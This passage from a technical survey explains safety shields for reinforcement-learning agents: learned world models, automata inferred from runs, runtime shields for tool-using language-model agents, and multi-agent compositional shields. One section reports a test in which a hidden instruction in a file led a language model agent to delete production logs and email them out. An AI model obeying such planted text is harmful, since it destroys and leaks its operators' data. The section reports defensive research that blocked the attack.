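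Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated risk over $n$ steps is within $\epsilon$ of the true risk if the model's error at each step, in every state, is at most $\epsilon/n$. This is a strong assumption. With their settings of $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the model's probability for any event may be off by at most 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that this accuracy may be necessary only in states that matter for safety, but nobody has checked whether the assumption holds for an Atari game. Even if it did, the shield would accept actions with up to a 10% chance of a violation within two seconds, and nothing guarantees that the backup policy avoids a violation. The shield offers hardly any protection early in training, when no part of the system has learned much.

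More recent work applies the idea to robots with cameras. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) returns to solving for the fixed point of the safety game, which in principle removes the need to choose a search depth. However, its latent state has 544 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so another neural network has to approximate the winning region.

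The world model may also be wrong about the failures the shield is meant to prevent. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model predicts that a robot will enter a failure region that its training data doesn't cover well, then predicts an impossible jump to a safe state. As a result, the shield underestimates the danger and can miss even failures that appeared in the training data.

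*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that such a shield can distinguish situations only by the details that the network's compression preserves. Two situations with the same latent state get the same verdict, just as two distances in the same cell of the car's grid do. Unlike the grid's cells, a neural network's compression has no boundaries that a designer can see. Training the compression on safety labels can help it keep the relevant details.

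*JEPA-Shield* (2026) translates the imagined future into a predicted path for the robot, surrounds the path with a safety margin calibrated on data, and keeps a proposed action only if a valid backup remains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses no world model. Its critic learns from one-step safety estimates how likely a whole course of action is to finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking each step separately, but the long-range estimate is again learned by the network, and no one has proved it correct.

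## Black-box environments with a learned abstraction

An agent can learn a neural world model from experience alone, but nobody can solve a safety game exactly on the long lists of numbers that such a model uses as states. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) instead learn a finite automaton, on which they can solve the game exactly. They start without a model, and the shield improves as the agent collects data.

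### From recorded runs to a shield

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent trains, and a program records each run as a sequence of inputs and outputs. An input consists of the agent's action and the environment's move. For the water tank, the output says whether the level is low, safe or high.
2. A learning algorithm infers a finite automaton that reproduces every recorded run.
3. The program combines this automaton with the safety automaton, as in the product game for the tank, and solves the game.
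4. The solution serves as a pre-shield while the agent collects more runs.

The learned automaton is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Any randomness must therefore be visible as a move by the environment. For the tank, the program has to observe how much water flowed in and out each second. The researchers removed all other randomness from their benchmarks.

The designer doesn't have to supply any transitions, but does have to choose which safety-relevant facts the outputs include. In a driving task, for example, the shield receives the car's position on a grid of 60-pixel squares and its heading in one of eight directions.

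### Merging a tree of runs

Waga and colleagues use a variant of an algorithm called RPNI (regular positive and negative inference). A very small task is enough to show how the original works. A robot starts in a corridor with a wall behind it. One step forward takes it to the edge of a pit, and a second step takes it over. Going back from the edge returns it to the start, and going back from the start leaves it where it is. The program knows none of this. It sees only whether each step was fine or ended in a fall, and it has recorded three runs:

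| Run | Actions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward, forward | fine, fall |
| 2 | back, forward | fine, fine |
| 3 | forward, back, forward | fine, fine, fine |

RPNI first arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch. Each node stands for the actions that lead to it, so this tree has seven nodes, including the root. The algorithm then works outwards from the root and merges each node with an earlier one unless the recorded results contradict this:

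- After "back", the only recorded continuation is a step forward, which was fine. A step forward from the root was also fine, so the two nodes merge.
- After "forward", another step forward ended in a fall. From the root it was fine, so this node becomes a second state.
- After "forward, back", a step forward was fine, so this node merges with the root.

A fall ends the run, so the result is an automaton with two states, the start and the edge. At the edge, stepping forward is unsafe, so the shield only lets the robot go back. Because merging treats "back, forward" as also leading to the edge, the shield blocks another step forward there too, although no run has tried one.

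### Actions that no run has tried

If no run has tried an action in some state, the automaton has no transition for it. The usual construction would block such an action, so the agent would never find out what it does. Waga and colleagues therefore send every missing transition to an extra state that counts as safe, much like the tank's paradise state. From there, the shield allows every action until the run ends.

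At the start there are no runs to learn from, so the shield allows every action and can't prevent early violations. Treating untried actions differently wouldn't solve this. Suppose the robot faces two unmarked doors with a pit behind one of them. Nothing it has observed shows which door that is, so a shield that lets it open a door may let it open the wrong one. A shield that blocks both doors is safe, but the robot learns nothing about either.

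### What a wrong merge does to the verdict

Now suppose the corridor has a single side door at its start, and a run ends just after the robot goes through it. Nothing in the data contradicts merging the node where that run ends with the root, so RPNI merges them.

If the door leads to a safe room, the shield is now too strict. It treats the room like the corridor, where a second step forward ends in a fall, so it blocks the second step in the room too. The robot then never records the run that would expose the mistake.

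If the pit is one step beyond the door, the shield wrongly allows the robot to step forward, because a first step forward is safe in the corridor, and the robot falls. The new run contradicts the merge, so the algorithm keeps the nodes apart the next time it builds the automaton. The algorithm therefore corrects a merge that hides a danger only after an accident, and it may never correct one that invents a danger.

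To avoid invented dangers, Waga and colleagues merge two nodes only if they share a recorded continuation longer than a threshold. A threshold of 1 would rule out every merge in the corridor example. They set the threshold as high as 5 when episodes are short, and lower it as episodes get longer. The threshold doesn't help with hidden dangers, because the shield allows any action that has no recorded transition, whether or not the node has merged with another.

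Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned automaton gives the same outputs as the real system for every sequence of inputs. The learning algorithm, RPNI, finds such an automaton once the data include a certain finite set of runs, but the shield may prevent some of those runs. They argue that the agent still becomes safe in the limit if it eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. They give no bound on the number of violations before then.

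### Seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues trained agents with and without the shield for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the task. The figures are averages over 30 training runs, and the reward is that of the best controller each run produced:

| Task | Unsafe training episodes without / with shield | Reward without / with shield | Minutes without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 / 177 | 919 / 922 | 31 / 101 |
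| Grid with a second robot | 6,996 / 5,623 | 0.37 / 0.07 | 3 / 76 |
| Walk along a cliff | 1,493 / 478 | −69 / −66 | 6 / 14 |
| Taxi | 8,723 / 38 | −148 / −93 | 6 / 10 |
| Car driving around a block | 6,403 / 5,662 | 28.8 / 29.8 | 14 / 168 |
| Robot on a sidewalk | 374 / 273 | 0.93 / 0.67 | 13 / 107 |
| Car racing | 180 / 42 | 376 / 622 | 128 / 209 |

The shield reduced violations by between 12% and more than 99%. On the sidewalk, the numbers vary so much between training runs that the difference could be due to chance. The taxi had the largest reduction, but its shield had the advantage that the program could learn from harmless collisions. Hitting a barrier only sometimes breaks the taxi, and the table counts only the breakdowns, while the shield's rule forbids hitting barriers at all. In most tasks, the program has to learn from the violations themselves.

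The final controllers were often slightly better with the shield, but not in the grid or sidewalk environments. In the grid, the share of test episodes without a violation fell from 80% without the shield to 73% with it. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield also blocked useful exploration when it generalized from past accidents.

Two of these tasks come from Alshiekh and colleagues, so we can compare the learned models with their handwritten ones. Their handwritten model of the tank took less than a second to solve and ruled out violations from the first episode. The learned model took 70 extra minutes and allowed 177 unsafe episodes. In the driving task, the learned shield allowed thousands of crashes, whereas a handwritten shield that tracked only which sides of the car were near a wall prevented every crash.

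### Learning the probabilities too

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow the environment to be random in ways that the program can't observe. They use the IoAlergia algorithm to learn an MDP. It builds a similar tree but also counts how often each branch occurs, and it merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them. With unlimited data, the learned MDP converges to the correct one, according to *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022). With little data, the algorithm may merge two nodes only because the agent has rarely visited them.

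During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can explore. In the final shield, they count any untried action as a violation. They tested agents with learned shields in grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits. In the larger mazes where the direct route passes close to the pits, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest of these mazes, the unshielded agents didn't reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes. In another set of mazes, where the pits lay farther from the best route, the shield made hardly any difference.

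Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require more prior knowledge. The user must specify which transitions exist, and the program learns only their probabilities. By default, it re-estimates them and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes, using intervals to allow for error.

An action with few samples has a wide interval, so a cautious shield blocks it, and the interval stays wide because the agent can't collect more samples. The shield therefore treats an action that the agent has hardly tried the same way as one known to be risky. To address this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it. This gave better results in some environments, but the shield then can't guarantee safety during training.

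In one test, an agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy violated the safety rule in 99% of episodes. With the learned shield, the violation rate fell to about 4%, roughly the same as with a shield built from the true probabilities. But the agent with the learned shield earned less than half as much reward.

In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk of an accident at each of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and had an accident in 40% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it always avoided accidents.

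*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) bases a post-shield on an autoencoder instead of a finite model. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns a compressed description of its input.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Some language models act as agents by calling tools, for instance to read a file or send an email. Researchers have built finite models for such agents by replacing the full conversation record with a few yes-or-no facts. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses such facts to build a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choice of actions, and then uses the chain to predict risk.

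*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses its model to block tool calls. The test environment is a file system with a protected directory. The model tracks whether the agent is in that directory, can write to files, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive command. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Halting hands control to a human and always counts as safe.

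The designer lists the possible outcomes of each call, and the program estimates their probabilities from logs, with a margin of error. If a call has too few samples in some state, the program assumes the worst outcome on the list. Waga and colleagues, by contrast, treat untried actions as safe. Assuming the worst is practical here because the logs come from normal operation, and the agent doesn't need to explore.

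Let $D(s)$ be the calls that the shield allows in state $s$, and let $C(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions that the logs don't rule out. The bound on the risk within $k$ steps is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 after halting. For any other state, it starts at 0 for $k = 0$, and then

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

This calculation estimates risk rather than solving a safety game, because no player is trying to stay safe. The first maximum picks the most dangerous call the shield allows, and the second picks the worst probabilities. The program then removes allowed calls one at a time until the bound for the starting state is below a chosen limit. The limit covers the whole task, because the calculation assumes the agent will make the worst allowed call at every step. For the same reason, one shield works for any language model,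 so a company can replace the model without recomputing the shield.

The researchers built a shield from 4,000 logged episodes in which a scripted agent never did anything dangerous. They then tested it with that agent and with small language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 39 of 150 episodes, a hidden instruction in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the largest model obeyed in 31 of these 39. With the shield, none of the seven controllers tested caused harm in any of 1,050 episodes, and the largest model completed its tasks as often as before.

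A shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact and calculated zero risk, because the dangerous sequences never appeared in the logs. An adversarial controller then caused harm every time.

The guarantee requires that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what happens next. Logs can disprove this but can't prove it, so a missing fact could go unnoticed. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data to check.

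*MENTOR* (2026) solves a game for a tool-using agent, but it takes the rules from a manual instead of learning them from runs. Several language models translate the manual into temporal logic, and a program turns the result into a game between the agent and its environment. During a task, another language model translates messages into the facts that the game uses, so the game's solution is only as reliable as both translations. The system then either warns the agent in text, which the agent could ignore, or prevents it from generating the forbidden call.

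### Who can supply a reliable model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. Like a sound abstraction, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, include too many effects rather than too few.

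The best argument for including a world model is that a guarantee about an action's consequences requires some account of what they could be. Waga and colleagues' experiments support this, because a shield that starts without one has to learn from accidents. Learning that way may be acceptable in a racing game, but not when the first accident would be catastrophic.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an open environment, such as a city or the internet. A model that leaves out a relevant outcome can't guarantee safety, while one that allows for anything people might do would classify almost every action as dangerous, as happened with the car whose brakes could always fail. Learning the model from data doesn't remove this problem, because the data may lack the event that matters. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) also points out that accurate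 predictions don't establish that a world model is safe to use, since its errors can spread into decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system operates. The shields in earlier sections support this, since the water tank's model could leave out the heater and PAC-MAN's could leave out the dots.

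*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues instead that agents should learn models that a program can check formally, and refine them whenever their predictions are wrong. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error. However, it describes a research programme, not a finished system, and correcting a model after a wrong prediction may be too late if the mistake does irreversible harm.

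The reply about incomplete models is convincing for narrow rules. "Don't delete production files without confirmation" depends on a few facts, and software largely determines what each call can do. The reply is much less convincing for a rule such as "don't cause serious harm to people", where almost anything might be relevant and people may change their behaviour in response to the system. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. No one has yet shown how to model an open environment completely enough to support a guarantee while still letting the agent do useful work.

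## Several agents and the growth of the joint game

Each shield described so far controls a single agent. Anything else that moves, such as the hostile second drone, is part of the environment. In a warehouse or on a motorway, many agents may learn at the same time, and whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do in the same step.

The obvious approach is to treat all the agents as one player that picks a joint action, meaning one action for each agent. If each of $m$ agents has $N$ abstract states and $A$ actions, the joint game has up to $N^m$ states and $A^m$ joint actions. For cars like the one near the cliff, with 40 states and three actions each, the numbers are:

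| Cars | Joint states | Joint actions | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 9 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 27 | 1.7 million |
| 10 | about $10^{16}$ | 59,049 | about $6 \times 10^{20}$ |

Solving the game still takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents, as a grid does with its number of dimensions.

These are upper limits, because agents often share part of the state. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses a building in which robots collect six flags while avoiding cameras. There are about 15,000 states with one robot and about 820 million with three, far fewer than $15{,}000^3$. These figures are consistent with counting the $2^6 = 64$ combinations of collected flags once rather than once per robot,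 since $234 \times 64 \approx 15{,}000$ and $234^3 \times 64 \approx 820$ million. Even so, joint games soon become too large. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues couldn't compute a joint shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

### When no agent can be safe alone

Each agent could instead have its own shield, which treats the other agents as opponents. This keeps the games small, but the agents may lose them even when the group could easily stay safe.

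Suppose two robots carry a tray, and at each step each robot can hold its end or lower it. The tray tips unless they do the same thing. Neither robot has an action that is safe whatever the other does, but together they can stay safe forever by always holding. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives a rule of this kind, under which an even number of agents has to pick a certain action.

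In other cases, separate shields exist but are too strict. Two robots stand on either side of a narrow doorway, and each can enter or wait. They collide only if both enter, so three of the four joint actions are safe. But each shield has to guard against the other robot entering, so both shields forbid entering and neither robot ever gets through. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to show that separate shields can exclude the best safe joint action.

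### Assumptions in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the small games but let some agents rely on others. In their main example, cars drive in a line, numbered from back to front. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and an agent controls each of the others. Every second, each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². It observes its own velocity, the velocity of the car in front and the gap between them. All gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and can no longer be controlled.

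Car 1, at the back, can keep a safe gap to car 2 without help. Car 2 can't guarantee a safe gap to car 3, because car 1 might run into car 2 and leave it stuck. Cars in this model can reverse, so car 3 could then back into car 2. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it wouldn't help, since car 2 can't make car 1 brake.

The solution is to let car 2 assume that car 1's shield prevents the collision. In general, each agent $i$ gets its own rule $\varphi_i$, and all the rules together must imply the joint safety specification. The agents have a fixed order, and agent $i$ may rely only on the rules of the agents before it. Its game comes about in three steps:

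1. Take the joint transition system and remove every joint action that the most permissive strategy for $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_{i-1}$ forbids.
2. Keep only the variables that agent $i$ observes, so that each observation stands for a block of joint states.
3. Solve the game on these blocks, as on the cells of a grid, with $\varphi_i$ as the safety specification.

For the cars, the assumption amounts to leaving collisions from behind out of the model, so each game needs only the three observed variables.

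By induction on the agents, the shields enforce the joint specification. Agent 1's shield relies on no assumptions about the other agents, so it enforces $\varphi_1$ whatever they do. Suppose the first $i-1$ shields enforce their rules. Together they form a winning strategy for those rules, and the most permissive strategy allows everything that any winning strategy allows. So these shields never allow a joint action that step 1 removed. Agent $i$'s game therefore contains every transition that can happen, and its shield enforces $\varphi_i$ as well.

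The argument fails if two agents rely on each other. If each robot at the doorway has the rule "we never both enter" and assumes that the other will enforce it, neither game contains the collision, both shields allow entering, and the robots collide. With a fixed order, the first robot can't rely on anyone, so it has to wait, and the second can now enter. The robots lose one of the three safe joint actions, but they don't have to communicate.

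### Ten cars and one small shield

Brorholt and colleagues compared the separate shields with a joint one:

| Cars | Gap must stay below | Joint shield | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 m | stopped after 12 h, less than 3% done | 6.5 s |
| 3 | 50 m | 78 min | 3 s |
| 10 | 200 m | out of reach | 6.5 s |

At a steady pace, the interrupted computation would have taken more than 16 days. Computing the separate shields takes no longer for ten cars than for three, because the agents have matching rules and observations and can all use copies of one shield. If velocities come in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, one agent's game has about 51,000 states, while the joint game for ten cars would have about $5 \times 10^{32}$.

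The separate shields also made it possible to train one car at a time. Since they rule out collisions from behind, what a car experiences depends only on the cars ahead of it. Training can therefore start at the front, and nothing that a later car learns changes the situation of an earlier one. The cost is the sum of all nine gaps over 100 seconds:

| Training method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the allowed actions | 71,871 |
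| One policy for all nine cars, with shields | only slightly lower |
| One car at a time, with shields | 26,435 |
| MAPPO, without shields, best policy | 16,854 |

A cost of 26,435 means an average gap of about 29 metres. The single policy chose among $3^9 = 19{,}683$ joint actions and hardly improved with more training. It used the same separate shields, so this isn't a comparison with a joint shield, which nobody could compute for ten cars. MAPPO, a standard algorithm for several agents, produced one policy with an average gap of about 19 metres, but crashes were possible under that policy. Other runs often had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for violations. The shielded cars had no violations in the evaluation.

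Training one car at a time may not give the best result for the whole line, because each agent minimizes only its own gap and ignores how its driving affects the cars behind.

In a second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another. No tank may exceed its capacity, and the two units that supply consumers mustn't run empty. One of these two can't ensure this alone, because its outside supplier can't cover the highest possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore extended the requirement not to run empty to every unit. The first three units can meet it without assumptions, and later units rely on earlier ones. Computing the shields took less than a second, and training one unit at a time reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for MAPPO.

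In both examples, people wrote the rules and chose the order. The paper calls finding suitable rules "an art" and leaves automating it to future work.

### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map instead of the agents. Each shield guards a region, for example a block of three by three cells, and controls whichever robots are in it. To cross a border, a robot needs permission from both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining. Otherwise it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. Each shield must also account for the possibility that a departing robot has to stay.

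The robots have to report their positions and intended actions at every step, and the shields have to exchange their decisions. The method also depends on the default action always being safe, as standing still is for a robot on a grid. A car heading for a cliff at full speed can't use that default because it can't stop immediately.

In four mazes, two robots never collided under either a joint shield or regional shields. With regional shields, the robots took 0.3 to 2.1 more steps on average to reach their targets, partly because of delays at borders. Regional shields also worked with four agents, too many for a joint shield. In two navigation tasks, unshielded agents had 207 and 14,419 collisions during training, while shielded agents had none.

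The saving disappears if many agents can gather in one region, because that region's game then grows like the joint one. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also found that agents can get stuck at borders because a shield rejects valid moves. Their method merges shields when agents come close to each other. Brorholt and colleagues object that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so don't guarantee safety forever.

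### Splitting a finished joint shield

Melcer and colleagues remove the need for agents to communicate at run time by computing the joint shield first and then dividing it among them. For each state of the shield, their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It accepts an action only if every joint action that becomes possible is safe.

At the doorway, the algorithm might start with both robots waiting. It can then give the first robot the right of way by allowing it to enter, but it can't also allow the second to enter, because both might do so at once. The robots lose as much freedom as they would under a fixed order of assumptions, but the algorithm can choose differently in each state.

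Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. The algorithm therefore rejects combinations that would leave the next state unclear. All agents have to observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as their relative positions.

In grid worlds with two robots, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the divided one allowed 22.07. The robots earned similar rewards with either. Computing the joint shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Splitting the shield ruled out few additional joint actions because robots that are far apart rarely restrict each other, but a crowded map could give a very different result.

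However, this method doesn't avoid the growth of the joint game. With only two agents, the joint shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states, and a version with momentum had 170,348. The researchers also report writing several versions of their abstractions with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting them right, and splitting the shield preserves any such error.

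Two later papers relax the requirements. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, address agents that don't all observe the same information. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a way to learn shields for cooperating agents that observe the full state, without requiring a model or safety specification in advance.

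### Holding everyone to one plan

El Mqirmi and colleagues use an abstraction that merges joint states only if they agree on the relevant facts and can match each other's moves with the same probabilities. Therefore, the rules they consider hold in the abstraction exactly when they hold in the full game. The program builds the abstraction automatically, but it needs the layout of the building and bounds on how likely each camera is to detect a robot.

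The rules allow limited risk. For example, the probability that the cameras catch a robot must be below 15% for the first robot and below 30% for each of the other two. Of 1,000 joint plans generated on the abstraction, only one met all the safety and performance requirements. The shield then held all three robots to that plan during training, so they could learn only how to carry it out. They also had to coordinate, because no robot could begin the next stage until all had finished the current one.

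This restricts the robots far more than the other methods do, because the shield also blocks other safe plans. But the limits apply to the whole run, which a threshold at each step can't ensure. Without the shield, robots departed from the plan in 61% of training episodes. Robots trained with the shield stayed within the limits when it was removed, and the second robot, which was caught most often, had a risk of about 12%.

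### Promises that depend on each other

A fixed order doesn't work for the tray if each robot's rule is "the tray stays level", because the first robot can't rely on the second and so can't guarantee this. A designer could replace the rule with a stricter one, such as "always hold", but would have to come up with the stricter rule first.

Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on each other by checking all their promises in a single computation. Let $x$ be a joint state together with the memory needed for each promise, and let $R^j$ be a non-empty set of actions for agent $j$. The program computes the winning region $W$ by removal, as in the first section, and counts a broken promise as unsafe. But it keeps a state $x$ only if it can find sets such that

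$$T(x,a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } a \in R^1 \times \cdots \times R^m.$$

Each agent's shield then allows the actions in its own set. For the tray, the program can choose "hold" for both robots. At the doorway, it can't let both robots choose freely, because one combination of actions causes a collision. The circular assumptions are safe here because the program checks every combination the shields allow.

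The program also searches for the promises. In six test tasks, it considered between 2 and 12,001 sets and certified between 1 and 390. During training, it tries different certified sets and favours those that bring high rewards. The agents have to agree on a set between episodes, but they don't need to communicate during an episode as long as each can work out its allowed actions from what it observes.

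In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If its shield can't assume that the others will stay on their plates, the runner has to keep out of the doorways. Once they promise to stay until it reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

For three of the tasks, including this one, no separate shields can enforce the original specification without such promises. In the others, agents with promises earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields and nearly as much as a single controller with a joint shield, though each result comes from only three training runs. The check still covers the joint states, so it needs more computation as the number of agents grows, and the tasks had only two or three agents each.
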